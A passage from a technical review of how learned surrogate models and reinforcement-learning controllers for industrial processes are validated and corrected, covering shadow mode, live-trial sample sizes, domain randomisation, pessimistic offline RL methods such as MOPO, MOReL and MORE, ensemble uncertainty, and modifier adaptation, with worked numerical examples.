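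Shadow mode cannot show the result of an action that the plant never took. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, tested a controller for conditioning tobacco leaves in what they call advisor mode. The controller, which uses model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, recommended settings for recorded batches, and its own model predicted what those settings would have produced. The predicted process capability was better than the recorded one in every batch tested.

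That comparison is circular, and it may also be biased because recorded quality includes random disturbances and sensor noise, which a model's predictions usually leave out. The predicted spread could therefore be narrower than the recorded spread even if the recommendations changed nothing.

A policy in shadow mode also encounters only the states that the existing controller produces. Suppose a faulty policy recommends a set-point one degree above the current one every five minutes. In shadow mode, the existing controller holds the temperature steady, so each recommendation looks like a harmless one-degree adjustment. If the policy ran the plant, the set-point would rise by 12 degrees in an hour.

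Operators at the Yokkaichi distillation column partly closed this gap by entering the policy's recommendations by hand, so the plant responded to them.

Shadow running can help engineers decide where to start a live trial. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) proposes a method in which an agent learns while a conventional controller runs the system, and estimates in which states it would receive more reward than that controller. A plant could at first give the agent control only in those states. The estimates still need testing, since the agent may have little evidence about actions that the conventional controller never takes.

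### Live trials with a fallback

A live trial measures the policy's return on the real line, where a bad policy can do damage, so engineers need to limit that damage. They can restrict the policy to one product, to a few hours when staff are present, or to a narrow band around the existing settings, and then widen these limits step by step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the old controller. The switch needs testing because a conventional controller that has been idle may have an outdated internal state and move a valve sharply when it takes over.

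If the policy overheats a batch and the old controller takes over to save it, the batch should still count in the policy's results. If engineers exclude such batches as interrupted, they leave out the policy's worst results and overestimate its performance.

How long a trial has to run depends on the size of the gain and on how much batches vary. Suppose engineers hope for a 1% gain in output, and output varies between batches with a standard deviation of 3%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. If the batches are independent, the number needed for each controller is

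$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 3^2}{1^2} \approx 141.1$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the gain. Rounded up, this means 142 batches with the new policy and 142 with the old controller. A reactor that finishes one batch a day would need more than nine months. A gain of 2% would take only 36 batches per controller, and a gain of 0.5% would take 566.

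With 20 batches per controller, the chance of detecting the 1% gain is just 18%. A significant result would also overstate the gain, because the measured gain would have to be at least 1.9%, nearly twice the true value, to reach significance. The same concern applies to DeepThermal's tests, which lasted an hour or two. If engineers also check a useless policy at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

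Detecting rare failures takes even more data. If all 142 batches with the new policy turn out well, the true rate of ruined batches could still be as high as 2.1%, at 95% confidence. Losses at that rate could easily cancel a 1% gain.

A good model can shorten the trial. Engineers simulate every real batch under matching conditions, run many more simulated batches, and correct the simulated average using the differences between the matched real and simulated results. If these results correlate at 0.9, 27 real batches per controller could be enough. At a correlation of 0.5, the number falls only to 106. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that matched robot trials can correlate weakly. To improve the match, the researchers use the same random seed in the real and simulated trials and average 20 simulated runs with starting positions within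 a 2 cm by 2 cm square.

Careful scheduling can reduce the number of test batches without any model. Engineers can split each lot of raw material, run one batch from it with each controller in random order, and compare the two. If differences between lots account for half of the variance between batches, they need 71 pairs, or 142 batches, which would take the reactor a little under five months.

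## Can training allow for a surrogate that is wrong?

The checks described so far all test a finished policy. Engineers can also allow for the surrogate's errors during training. They can vary the surrogate so that the policy does not depend on one version of it, or lower the predicted reward wherever the surrogate seems unreliable.

### Training on many versions of the model

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new values for uncertain parameters, such as friction or material strength, before each run. *Noise injection* disturbs the measurements or the process at every step, as the ink-printing study did with a noise model fitted to real prints. In both cases, a single policy has to cope with all the variation.

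Let $J_m(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in version $m$ of the model. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the best average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of versions:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[J_m(\pi)\big]$$

*Robust optimisation* looks for the policy with the best worst case over a set $\mathcal{G}$ of versions:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in \mathcal{G}} J_m(\pi)$$

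These objectives can lead to different choices. Suppose a press can run fast or slow, and the steel is either as hard as the supplier states or harder. The table gives the yield in each case and the average if both kinds of steel are equally likely.

| Setting | Steel as stated | Harder steel | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96% | 84% | 90% | 84% |
| Slow | 90% | 88% | 89% | 88% |

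Domain randomisation leads to the fast setting and robust optimisation to the slow one. Compared with the fast setting, the slow setting gives a yield 6 points lower if the supplier was right and 4 points higher if the steel is harder. The averaged objective used in domain randomisation would therefore favour the slow setting only if harder steel had a probability above 60%. The worst-case objective used in robust optimisation does not depend on probability, so one far-fetched version in the set can determine which setting is chosen.

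A milder form of robustness minimises the largest *regret*, which is how far a setting falls short of the best setting for a given kind of steel. The fast setting's largest regret is 4 points and the slow setting's is 6, so the fast setting is better by this rule.

### What does robustness cost when the model was right?

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares domain randomisation and the regret form of robust control with the simplest approach, fitting a model and treating it as exact. The paper studies linear systems, for which much of the comparison can be worked out mathematically.

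In one of their examples, a deviation from the target grows by 5% per step unless the controller acts. The penalty per step is the squared deviation plus 1,000 times the squared control action, which favors small actions. Suppose the fitted model puts the growth at 1% instead of 5%. The best controller for that model removes 4.24% of the deviation per step. On the real system, each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so the deviation keeps growing and the long-run penalty has no limit.

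If the engineers consider any growth up to 5% plausible and design for 5%, the controller removes about 10.6% of the deviation per step and keeps the real system stable. But if the growth were really 1%, this controller's cost would be about 67 per step (for random disturbances with a variance of 1), which is 53% higher than the best possible controller's cost of about 44.

Domain randomisation also avoids the unstable controller if it samples enough high growth rates, because a single infinite cost makes the average infinite. The two objectives differ more when the worst outcome is bounded, as with the yield of a press.

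The benefit of allowing for errors in the model depends on the amount of data. In simulations of a system with three state variables, Fujinami and colleagues found that domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than the approach that treats the fitted model as correct. As data accumulated, domain randomisation caught up with that approach, while robust control improved more slowly. They proved that domain randomisation is efficient with a lot of data, provided that the range of sampled models shrinks as the estimates improve. They did not prove its advantage with little data, which appeared only in the simulations.

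All of this assumes that the real system is one of the possible versions of the model. Varying the friction does not help with a delay that the simulator leaves out, unless the variation happens to make the policy cautious enough to cope. Similarly, with the noisy temperature sensor from earlier, if engineers vary the slope between 0.7 and 0.9 because the plant data seem to support that range, no version has the true slope of 1.

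### Lowering the reward where the model is unreliable

A surrogate fitted to plant data is usually least accurate where the data are sparse. Pessimistic training makes those regions less attractive to the controller. Most later work follows the approach of two methods from 2020.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

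where $u$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument for it starts from an exact expression for the sim-to-real gap when the rewards are known and only the transitions are wrong:

$$J_M(\pi) - J_R(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The average is over runs of the policy in the model. $G$ is the model's error in the expected value of the next state, where "value" means the policy's real return from that state onwards. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as $\gamma |G|$ everywhere, the penalised return in the model cannot exceed the real return. Training then raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return, and the policy can no longer score highly by exploiting the model's errors.

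The guarantee requires a large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of a state can be anything from 0 to 100. If $u$ is the share of probability that the model misplaces, $\lambda$ has to be 99, so misplacing 1% lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the whole reward for a perfect step. The true error is also unknown. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate it with a heuristic based on the variance that the learned model predicts, so the guarantee no longer holds.

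*MOReL* (2020) classifies each combination of state and action as known or unknown. A simulated run that enters an unknown combination receives a large negative reward and moves to a HALT state it cannot leave. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar conditions, whereas a halt rules this out.

The earlier example with twenty settings shows the effect of $\lambda$. All twenty have a true yield of 90%, against 91% for the existing setting, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point inside the plant data and 4 points outside. Suppose $u$ equals these standard deviations exactly, although no real method is guaranteed to be this accurate. The table gives the chance that at least one of the twenty appears to beat 91% after the penalty, and the chance that a truly better setting, with a yield of 94%, does so.

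| $\lambda$ | At least one of the twenty worse settings | A 94% setting inside the data | A 94% setting outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 1 | 74% | 98% | 40% |
| 2 | 13% | 84% | 11% |

A penalty of two standard deviations prevents most of the bad changes, but it also keeps the controller from finding most of the good changes outside the data, where any remaining improvements to a well-tuned line are most likely to be.

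Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, found the same trade-off with a four-legged robot. Their surrogate has five prediction networks, and the penalty is based on how much they disagree. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the surrogate but failed badly on the true dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still, while a value of 1 worked. They learned this by testing the policies on the true dynamics, so a factory that chose $\lambda$ this way would have to run the bad policies on its production line too.

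They also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware. They show the result on video but give no scores. The data came from a skilled controller and contained no falls, so the penalty mainly had to keep the policy close to behaviour that already worked.

### How does MORE filter simulated data?

DeepThermal, the system that advises operators of coal-fired power stations, uses an algorithm called MORE. Zhan and colleagues designed it on the view that sparse data alone is a poor reason to distrust a surrogate, which may still predict well where data is sparse if the pattern is simple. MORE therefore applies one test to the surrogate and another to the data.

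1. The algorithm first trains the policy on plant records alone, along with networks that estimate future rewards and safety costs.
2. It picks recorded states and runs the surrogate forward from them for a few steps, with the current policy choosing the actions.
3. At each simulated step, it adds small random disturbances to the state and action several times and calculates the variance of the resulting changes in the prediction. If this sensitivity is above a threshold, it discards the step.
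4. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, estimates how common each remaining combination of state and action is in the records. Common combinations keep their full reward, and rare ones get a reduced reward.
5. The policy then trains on a mixture of real steps, simulated steps with full reward and simulated steps with reduced reward. A separate term keeps its safety costs, such as violations of pressure limits, below a set level.

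The thresholds are percentiles of the same measures on the plant records. For a density score $p$ below the threshold $l$, the reduced reward is

$$\hat r \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\hat r}{1 + \kappa\,(l - p)}$$

For instance, with $\kappa = 2$ and a score 0.5 below the threshold, the reward halves. This works only for positive rewards, which DeepThermal uses. Halving a reward of −10 would raise it to −5, turning the penalty into a bonus.

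The sensitivity test is weak because it measures the surrogate's steepness, not its error. For a straight line, the variance is proportional to the square of the slope, so a surrogate whose slope is 0.8 because of a noisy sensor appears 36% less sensitive than one with the correct slope of 1. A network that ignores the control settings, as some of Google's cooling networks did, would show no sensitivity to them.

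Zhan and colleagues compared MORE with other methods on simulated walking robots. The "medium" data come from one partly trained policy. The "mixed" data are more varied because they come from the whole course of training up to a set level. The column without pessimism shows results for MBPO, the method MOPO builds on. The last column gives the best of four methods that learn from the records without a surrogate. Scores for the trained policies are averages over five training runs.

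| Task | Average in the data | No pessimism | MOPO | MORE | Best without a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,953 | 3,234 | 4,972 | 5,970 | 5,370 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,022 | 140 | 892 | 1,264 | 1,752 |
| Walker2d, medium | 498 | 583 | 817 | 3,649 | 3,733 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 2,301 | 5,593 | 6,313 | 5,790 | 5,419 |
| Hopper, mixed | 471 | 1,601 | 2,177 | 2,100 | 689 |
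| Walker2d, mixed | 358 | 1,019 | 1,791 | 1,947 | 1,161 |

MORE came first in two of the six tasks, second in three and third in one. MOPO beat it on two of the mixed data sets, and methods without a surrogate beat it on two of the medium ones. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, so the close results, such as 2,100 against 2,177, may be due to chance.

The evidence for pessimism in general is stronger than the evidence for MORE in particular. Both penalised methods beat the unpenalised one in all six tasks. On the medium Hopper data, the policy trained without pessimism scored 140, about a seventh of what the policy that generated the data had scored. But methods with no surrogate got the best results in two of the three medium tasks, which is a little worrying because the medium data come from a single controller and so resemble most plant records more closely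 than the mixed data do.

The best filter strictness depended on the data. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, a sensitivity threshold at the 70th percentile, which discards less, worked better than one at the 40th, while the reverse was true on the medium data. The density threshold behaved similarly, with the 10th percentile better for mixed data and the 40th better for medium. A good surrogate therefore calls for a lenient filter and a poor one for a strict filter. The researchers tested the thresholds on only one kind of robot, but the pattern is plausible. It poses a problem for a plant, which cannot choose thresholds by scoring policies on the real system before one goes live. DeepThermal's plant tests do not resolve this, since none of them compared the policy with one trained without the filters.

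### Telling ignorance from ordinary variation

A penalty on the total spread of a surrogate's predictions applies to ordinary process variation (aleatoric uncertainty) as well as to a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). To penalize only the lack of data, Feng built a surrogate from five generative networks, each of which produces many possible outcomes for the same settings. Feng could then measure the disagreement between the five networks separately from the average spread within each.

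Disagreement among the networks is not enough to show where the surrogate is unreliable. Feng took records from a production line, replaced some of the seven inputs with random values and measured how much the networks disagreed. Disagreement rose until three inputs were random and then fell as more were replaced, even though the inputs were becoming less like the original data. The proposed explanation is that very far from the data, each network predicts such a wide spread of values that the spreads overlap. A method based only on disagreement could therefore rate the surrogate as most reliable where its predictions are worst.

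Feng's rule uses both measures. If the spread is above a threshold, the setting receives a fixed, very low reward. Otherwise, the reward falls in proportion to the disagreement. The table adds the penalised methods to the earlier turbine benchmark results. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Random data | Cautious data |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that produced the data | −247 | −216 |
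| No penalty | −254 | −436 |
| Penalty in the style of MOReL | −258 | −344 |
| Penalty in the style of MOPO | −239 | −223 |
| Feng's penalty | −207 | −201 |
| Feng's penalty, simpler networks | −270 | −320 |

On the cautious data, the MOPO-style penalty undid nearly all the damage but did not improve on the existing controller. Only Feng's method beat that controller on both data sets, by about 7% on the cautious data. How well a penalty works is limited by the quality of the uncertainty estimates it receives. In the last row, the same penalty gave −320 when applied to a more common type of network, which assumes bell-shaped errors.

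Feng also used the method on a real line that machines worm gears for car steering systems. An optimiser learned from 19,760 production records to choose four machining parameters for given ambient conditions. Each gear is a separate decision, so this involved no reinforcement learning over time. The paper reports that the share of acceptable gears rose by 9% after deployment, but not how long the trial lasted or how the comparison was made.

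That result also does not show that the penalty was responsible. Running the alternatives on the line was not feasible, so Feng compared them by off-policy evaluation. Weighted importance sampling estimated the expected share of acceptable gears at 86% with the penalty and 85% without it. A second estimator, which combines those weights with a fitted model of the reward, gave 94% and 80%. The estimated benefit of the penalty is therefore 1 or 14 percentage points, depending on the estimator.

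### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Most pessimistic methods rely on disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions are supposed to match where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere. But models trained on the same data can all make the same error, as in the earlier example of the noisy temperature sensor.

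Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested what happens when the process changes. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three networks predict the result from camera images. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the typical error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, but disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its previous level. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

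The reason is that the training data had only one level of friction. The block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Training therefore did little to make the networks use the block's earlier motion, and removing that motion from their inputs changed the one-step error by at most a few per cent. A change in friction appears only in that motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because none of its members would use the motion.

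Their result comes from one simulated task and three networks trained much less than the published model, and they do not claim that MOPO or MOReL fail. But a factory's records often have the same gap. If every batch in the data came from one steel supplier, nothing in the data would make an ensemble's predictions diverge for another supplier's steel that looks the same to the sensors. In the slippery-floor test, the difference between the predicted and observed next image did rise to 2.08 times its normal level, but that difference can be measured only once the system is running.

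Disagreement is more useful for ranking ordinary predictions by difficulty. Under the original friction, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error in the kinds of situations produced by a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 under random behaviour. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that in another type of image-based model, the uncertainty estimate stopped tracking the accumulated error during long simulated runs, so the predicted reward was too high. These models all work on compressed images, and surrogates with a few dozen named sensor readings may behave better.

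There is some evidence that disagreement shows which of a surrogate's predictions have larger errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined the released version of the surrogate for the four-legged robot, which uses joint angles, speeds and similar readings. A hundred steps ahead, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, but it was far too small. If it had matched the size of the errors, about 68% of them would have fallen within one standard deviation. Only 4.6% did.

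One cause of the underestimate is easy to fix. At each step, the software gives all five networks the same averaged prediction as their next input, which pulls their predictions back together. When each network continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. A larger $\lambda$ would make up for a uniform underestimate, but this one grows as the run gets longer, so a $\lambda$ that suits the early steps is too small for later ones. Singh used data from one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so the effect on performance is unknown.

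Pessimism therefore helps with distribution shift, but not with wrong surrogates in general. It can keep a policy out of regions that the records do not cover, but biased sensors, operators' habits and changes since the data were collected cause errors inside the covered region, where the penalty is smallest.

### Can a policy be too cautious to learn anything?

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a drawback of pessimism with a choice between two actions. In the records, action A succeeds half the time and action B has never been tried. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent chooses A forever, however good B may be. An agent trained on the average over many plausible models, with a memory of its own results, learns to try B a few times and keep whichever action works better.

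Suppose a line makes 100 parts and the agent tries B on the first ten. If B succeeds 30% of the time, the line loses two good parts on average during the trial. If B succeeds 70% of the time and the agent then stays with it, the line gains 20. Trying B looks less attractive if one bad trial can crack a die, a loss this example leaves out.

Ni and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm and tested it on 33 simulated data sets. It was about as good overall as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven data sets. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or mediocre but reasonably varied. Data from a line that experienced setters have tuned for years show good results from a narrow range of settings, so such a line has less to gain from a less pessimistic method. The algorithm is still somewhat cautious, since it stops simulated runs when the models in the ensemble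 disagree too much.

A similar objection applies to domain randomisation. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the humanoid-robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas, argues that excessive randomisation makes policies conservative and that developers have moved towards measuring the real machine more carefully instead. It adds that strict realism can also prevent learning. If a robot doubles in every dimension, the stiffness its joints need rises about 16-fold but the available motor torque rises only 8-fold. The random movements an agent makes to explore then keep hitting the torque limits, and it learns little.

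One proposal is to train a policy first in an easy simulator, without joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second network learns to predict how the robot's body moves under that policy. A new policy then learns to imitate those movements in a simulator that engineers have carefully matched to the hardware. The team behind the proposal used this method to get their Apollo humanoid to walk, but they report no comparison with a policy trained in the usual way, so the case study doesn't show whether the method works better.

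This is more an argument against too much robustness, and against introducing realism too early, than against robustness itself. The final policy still trains in the more accurate simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that transfer can succeed without an exact copy of reality if the policy tolerates the remaining differences. Measured variation is a better guide than guesswork to how wide the training range should be, and the results of Fujinami and colleagues suggest narrowing that range as data accumulate.

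A policy can also avoid some of the performance loss by identifying which version of the process it is controlling. In the press example, a policy that recognised the harder steel could run fast on ordinary steel and slow on hard steel, for an average yield of 92% instead of 90% or 89%. Training across many versions can produce such a policy if it receives recent measurements as well as the current one. The policy also needs a sign of the hardness, such as a higher punch force, early enough to slow the press before the part is spoiled.

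## Can data from the real line correct the error?

Pessimism and randomisation help a policy cope with errors in the surrogate, but they don't correct those errors. Once a policy or a new setting has run on the line, engineers can compare the result with the prediction. They can use the difference to refit the simulator's parameters, add a learned correction to the simulator, continue training the policy on the line, or adjust the set-points directly. These options remove different errors, and some need far more trials than others.

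### Refitting the simulator's parameters

*System identification* chooses the parameter values with which a simulator best reproduces measured data. If the simulator predicts $\hat y(u;\theta)$ for settings $u$ and parameters $\theta$, the usual update after $k$ trials is

$$\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(y_i - \hat y(u_i;\theta)\big)^2$$

Engineers then optimise the settings or retrain the policy in the refitted simulator, try the result on the plant and repeat. This works well if the simulator's equations are right and only its parameter values are wrong. The pinion team did this on a small scale when they tuned the spring in their model to match a real press.

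The data must also be able to determine the parameters. Cronrath (2023), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Digital Twins for Intelligent Automation*, calls a parameter identifiable if the history of inputs and outputs eventually fixes its value. If a furnace's heating rate depends only on the ratio of the heater's efficiency to the load's heat capacity, doubling both leaves every prediction unchanged, so data from one product cannot determine them separately. A model with both values wrong can fit that data and still predict the wrong heating rate when the plant switches to a heavier product.

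If the equations are wrong, refitting may not help at all. Take a process whose real yield is $91 - 0.05x^2$ at $x$ degrees from the best temperature, and a model that predicts $\theta - 0.02(x-5)^2$. The model's curve is too flat and peaks 5 degrees too high, and its only adjustable parameter, $\theta$, moves the whole curve up or down. The engineers run the plant at the model's optimum, $x = 5$, and measure a yield of 89.75. They set $\theta$ to 89.75 to match the measurement, but the model's optimum is still $x = 5$. However often they repeat this, the plant stays 1.25 points below its best yield.

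Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) review this problem in process engineering in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*. They write that the conditions under which refitting the model leads to the plant's true optimum are hard to achieve and verify.

### Correcting what the simulator predicts

Engineers can instead keep the simulator and learn its errors. For a simulator $f_{\text{sim}}$ that predicts the next state, the corrected prediction is

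$$\hat s' = f_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + r(s,a)$$

where $r$ is a model fitted to the differences between measured and simulated next states. The correction can represent effects that no parameter in the simulator covers. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, it can greatly improve accuracy, but the corrected model may be no better than the physics alone when conditions differ drastically from the training data.

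Adding a correction to the state requires software that lets engineers overwrite the state in the middle of a run. *Grounded action transformation* avoids this by changing the action on its way into the simulator. Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, replace the policy's action $a$ with

$$g(s,a) = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,\, f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big)$$

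Here $f_{\text{real}}$ predicts what the real machine would do, and $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$ finds the action that produces the same result in the simulator. If a unit of heating raises the real temperature by 0.8 °C and the simulated temperature by 1 °C, the simulator applies 8 units when the policy commands 10. The policy then learns to command 12.5 units for a rise of 10 °C.

The team runs the current policy on the real machine, trains $g$ on the recorded data, trains the policy in the altered simulator, and tests the result on the machine. The team has to repeat these steps because of distribution shift, which the convection study countered in the same way by updating its surrogate on the policy's own data.

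Hanna and colleagues used the method to teach a small humanoid robot to walk, and it walked 43.27% faster than with a state-of-the-art hand-coded controller. However, repeating a failed trial costs much less with a walking robot than with a press whose die has cracked.

This correction cannot fix some differences. If someone opens the furnace door and the temperature drops, a simulated heater that can only add heat cannot reproduce the drop. Random behaviour is also hard to correct. Suppose a sticky valve delivers either all of the commanded heat or none. A correction that predicts a single outcome would train the policy as if the valve always delivered half. Hanna and colleagues found that their original method could fail when transitions were random, and developed a version that learns a distribution of outcomes. On a rough surface, only the newer version produced a stable walk.

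Hidden states limit both kinds of correction. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a robot that observes the same state on snow and on dry ground but moves differently on each. A correction that depends only on the observed state and action has to average the two movements, just as a surrogate without wear-sensor data averages over new and worn tools.

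### Training the policy further on the line

*Fine-tuning* leaves the simulator alone and continues the policy's training with real rewards. With policy parameters $\phi$ and step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \alpha\, \nabla_\phi J_R(\pi_\phi)$$

with the gradient estimated from runs on the line. Because the real return $J_R$ has replaced the predicted return, fine-tuning can compensate for errors that nobody has identified, such as a delay or an unknown loss of heat. It cannot make up for information that the policy does not receive, and if the quality sensor is biased, training will follow the bias.

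Training on the real line also takes many trials, as the convection study showed. Cronrath adds that a policy that starts well can "catastrophically" forget what it has learned during further training unless developers modify the algorithm.

### Correcting the slope at the operating point

An optimiser does not need a model that is right everywhere. To find the top of a curve, it needs to know which way is up from where it stands. *Modifier adaptation* uses plant data to correct exactly that. At the current setting $x_k$, engineers estimate the slope of the real yield $Y$ and compare it with the slope of the modelled yield $\hat Y$. They add the difference to the model as a straight line:

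$$\hat Y_k(x) = \hat Y(x) + \lambda_k\,(x - x_k), \qquad \lambda_k = Y'(x_k) - \hat Y'(x_k)$$

In the example where refitting failed, the real slope at $x = 5$ is −0.5 points per degree, while the modelled slope is 0. The correction is therefore −0.5, and the model's optimum finally moves. But it moves to $x = -7.5$, well past the true optimum at 0, because the model's peak is too flat. Repeating the procedure makes things worse. Engineers therefore usually take only a fraction $K$ of the proposed step:

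$$x_{k+1} = x_k + K\,(x^*_{k+1} - x_k)$$

where $x^*_{k+1}$ is the corrected model's optimum. The table shows what happens with the full step and with $K = 0.3$.

| Trial | Setting, full step | Yield | Setting, $K = 0.3$ | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 89.75 | 5.00 | 89.75 |
| 2 | −7.50 | 88.19 | 1.25 | 90.92 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 84.67 | 0.31 | 91.00 |

In this example, the full step would also converge if the model's peak were more than half as sharp as the real one.

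Limits on pressure or temperature are corrected the same way. If the model predicts 95 bar and the plant measures 98, engineers add 3 bar to the predicted pressure and correct its slope before searching for the next setting. Marchetti and colleagues prove that if the procedure converges, it ends at a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum of the plant, even if the model's equations are wrong. That point may be only a local optimum, and the plant can still exceed a limit before reaching it, so a margin is sensible.

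Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin tested the method on a physical system of three tanks, which is much simpler than a production line.

Measuring the slope is the hard part. Suppose each yield measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Engineers who compare one run 1 degree above the current setting with one run 1 degree below get a slope with a standard error of 0.35 points per degree, and the true slope is only 0.5. Moving 5 degrees each way cuts the standard error to 0.07, but one of the two runs then yields 86%. Matching that precision with 1-degree steps would take 25 pairs of runs. With 20 set-points, even a single noisy estimate of all the slopes takes 21 runs, one at the current settings and one for each set-point changed.

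Marchetti (2009) reduces the need for separate experiments by estimating slopes from the successive settings that the optimiser tries anyway. Each new setting must keep the error of the slope estimate within a bound, which sometimes means accepting a smaller improvement.

### Sixteen ways to adjust a car-body fixture

Engineers can also stop using the model after it has supplied a starting point, and search for better set-points on the line itself. One such method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), changes every set-point at once in a random direction $\delta$, whose entries are +1 or −1. It then runs the opposite change and updates the settings by

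$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \alpha\, \frac{Y(u_k + c\,\delta) - Y(u_k - c\,\delta)}{2c}\;\delta$$

where $c$ is the size of the trial change. This takes two runs per update, whether there are two set-points or twenty. Each estimate is crude, but the errors tend to cancel over many updates.

*How Useful is Learning in Mitigating Mismatch* (Cronrath and Lennartson, 2022) compared SPSA with 15 other algorithms on a problem from car manufacturing. Before a robot joins sheet-metal parts, adjustable pins called locators hold them in position. A digital twin computes the best locator positions, but the real locators can deviate from the twin because of wear or damage. The comparison covered a bracket with 12 locators, a door frame with 19 and a pillar with 20. The "real" fixture was also simulated. The study sampled many random mismatches and let each algorithm adjust the locators using the measured shape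 of the finished assembly.

They used three measures:

- how many trials an algorithm needed to reach a required quality
- the best quality it found within a limited number of trials, set at 100
- its *regret*, the total quality lost over all trials compared with a controller that always chose the best positions

Regret matters in a factory because every trial produces a part. Suppose two algorithms both take 100 trials to find the best setting, but one loses 0.1 points per trial and the other loses 2. They tie on the second measure, but their regrets are 10 and 200 points.

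Without measurement noise, local methods that follow the gradient did best on all three measures, including the best result within 100 trials. With noise, some of them failed completely, probably because they compared runs at nearly identical settings and the noise hid the difference. In the noisy tests, SPSA beat almost every other algorithm on all three measures. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one, ranked highly except on regret. The other methods that the study classes as learning methods, including the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG, generally did worse than the conventional optimisers. Cronrath and Lennartson conclude that a generic learning algorithm is "not very" useful for this task.

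That result is unsurprising for this task, because the problem is fixed and smooth and the twin supplies a good starting point. A neural network's main advantage is that it can apply what it has learned in one situation to another, but this task presented only one situation at a time. A hundred trials are also very few for an algorithm like DDPG. The result is good evidence against using generic reinforcement learning to retune a fixed set of positions, but it is less relevant to processes in which every part is different. Cronrath notes that the gradient methods, by contrast, do not learn from the data they collect and so start again with each new problem.

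### Does learning help when every part is different?

An earlier study, *Enhancing digital twins through reinforcement learning* (Cronrath, Rezaei Aderiani and Lennartson, 2019), tested that harder case. It simulated the same bracket but gave the agent a scan of each pair of parts, with about 2,500 points per part. The agent proposed positions for the 12 locators. The software used the proposal only if the agent's uncertainty estimates suggested that quality would stay above set limits. Otherwise it used the twin's positions.

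The figures in Cronrath's thesis are more modest than the abstract's description of fast adaptation and improved performance. Over 10,000 assemblies, average quality was about 0.25% higher than with the twin alone. The improvement came after a few assemblies in the best case and after 2,000 in the worst, which is about 33 hours at one assembly per minute.

The limits did not always hold either. Each assembly was supposed to reach at least 95% of the twin's usual performance, but about 2.07% fell short, and the worst scored 38.5%. The agent estimated its uncertainty with neural networks, whose estimates can be badly wrong early in training. A fixed range of locator positions that engineers already know to be safe would be more dependable.

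Sjöberg, Önnheim and colleagues studied locators that drift in *Online geometry assurance in individualized production by feedback control and model calibration* (2023). Their controller estimates the current offset after each assembly and corrects the twin's positions. According to Cronrath's summary, this gave significant gains for the bracket but little or none for a car door, whose quality hardly depended on the offset.

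The controller also had to choose between making the next assembly as good as possible and learning more about the offset. When it optimized only the next assembly, it could lose track of the drift, and quality sometimes became extremely poor.

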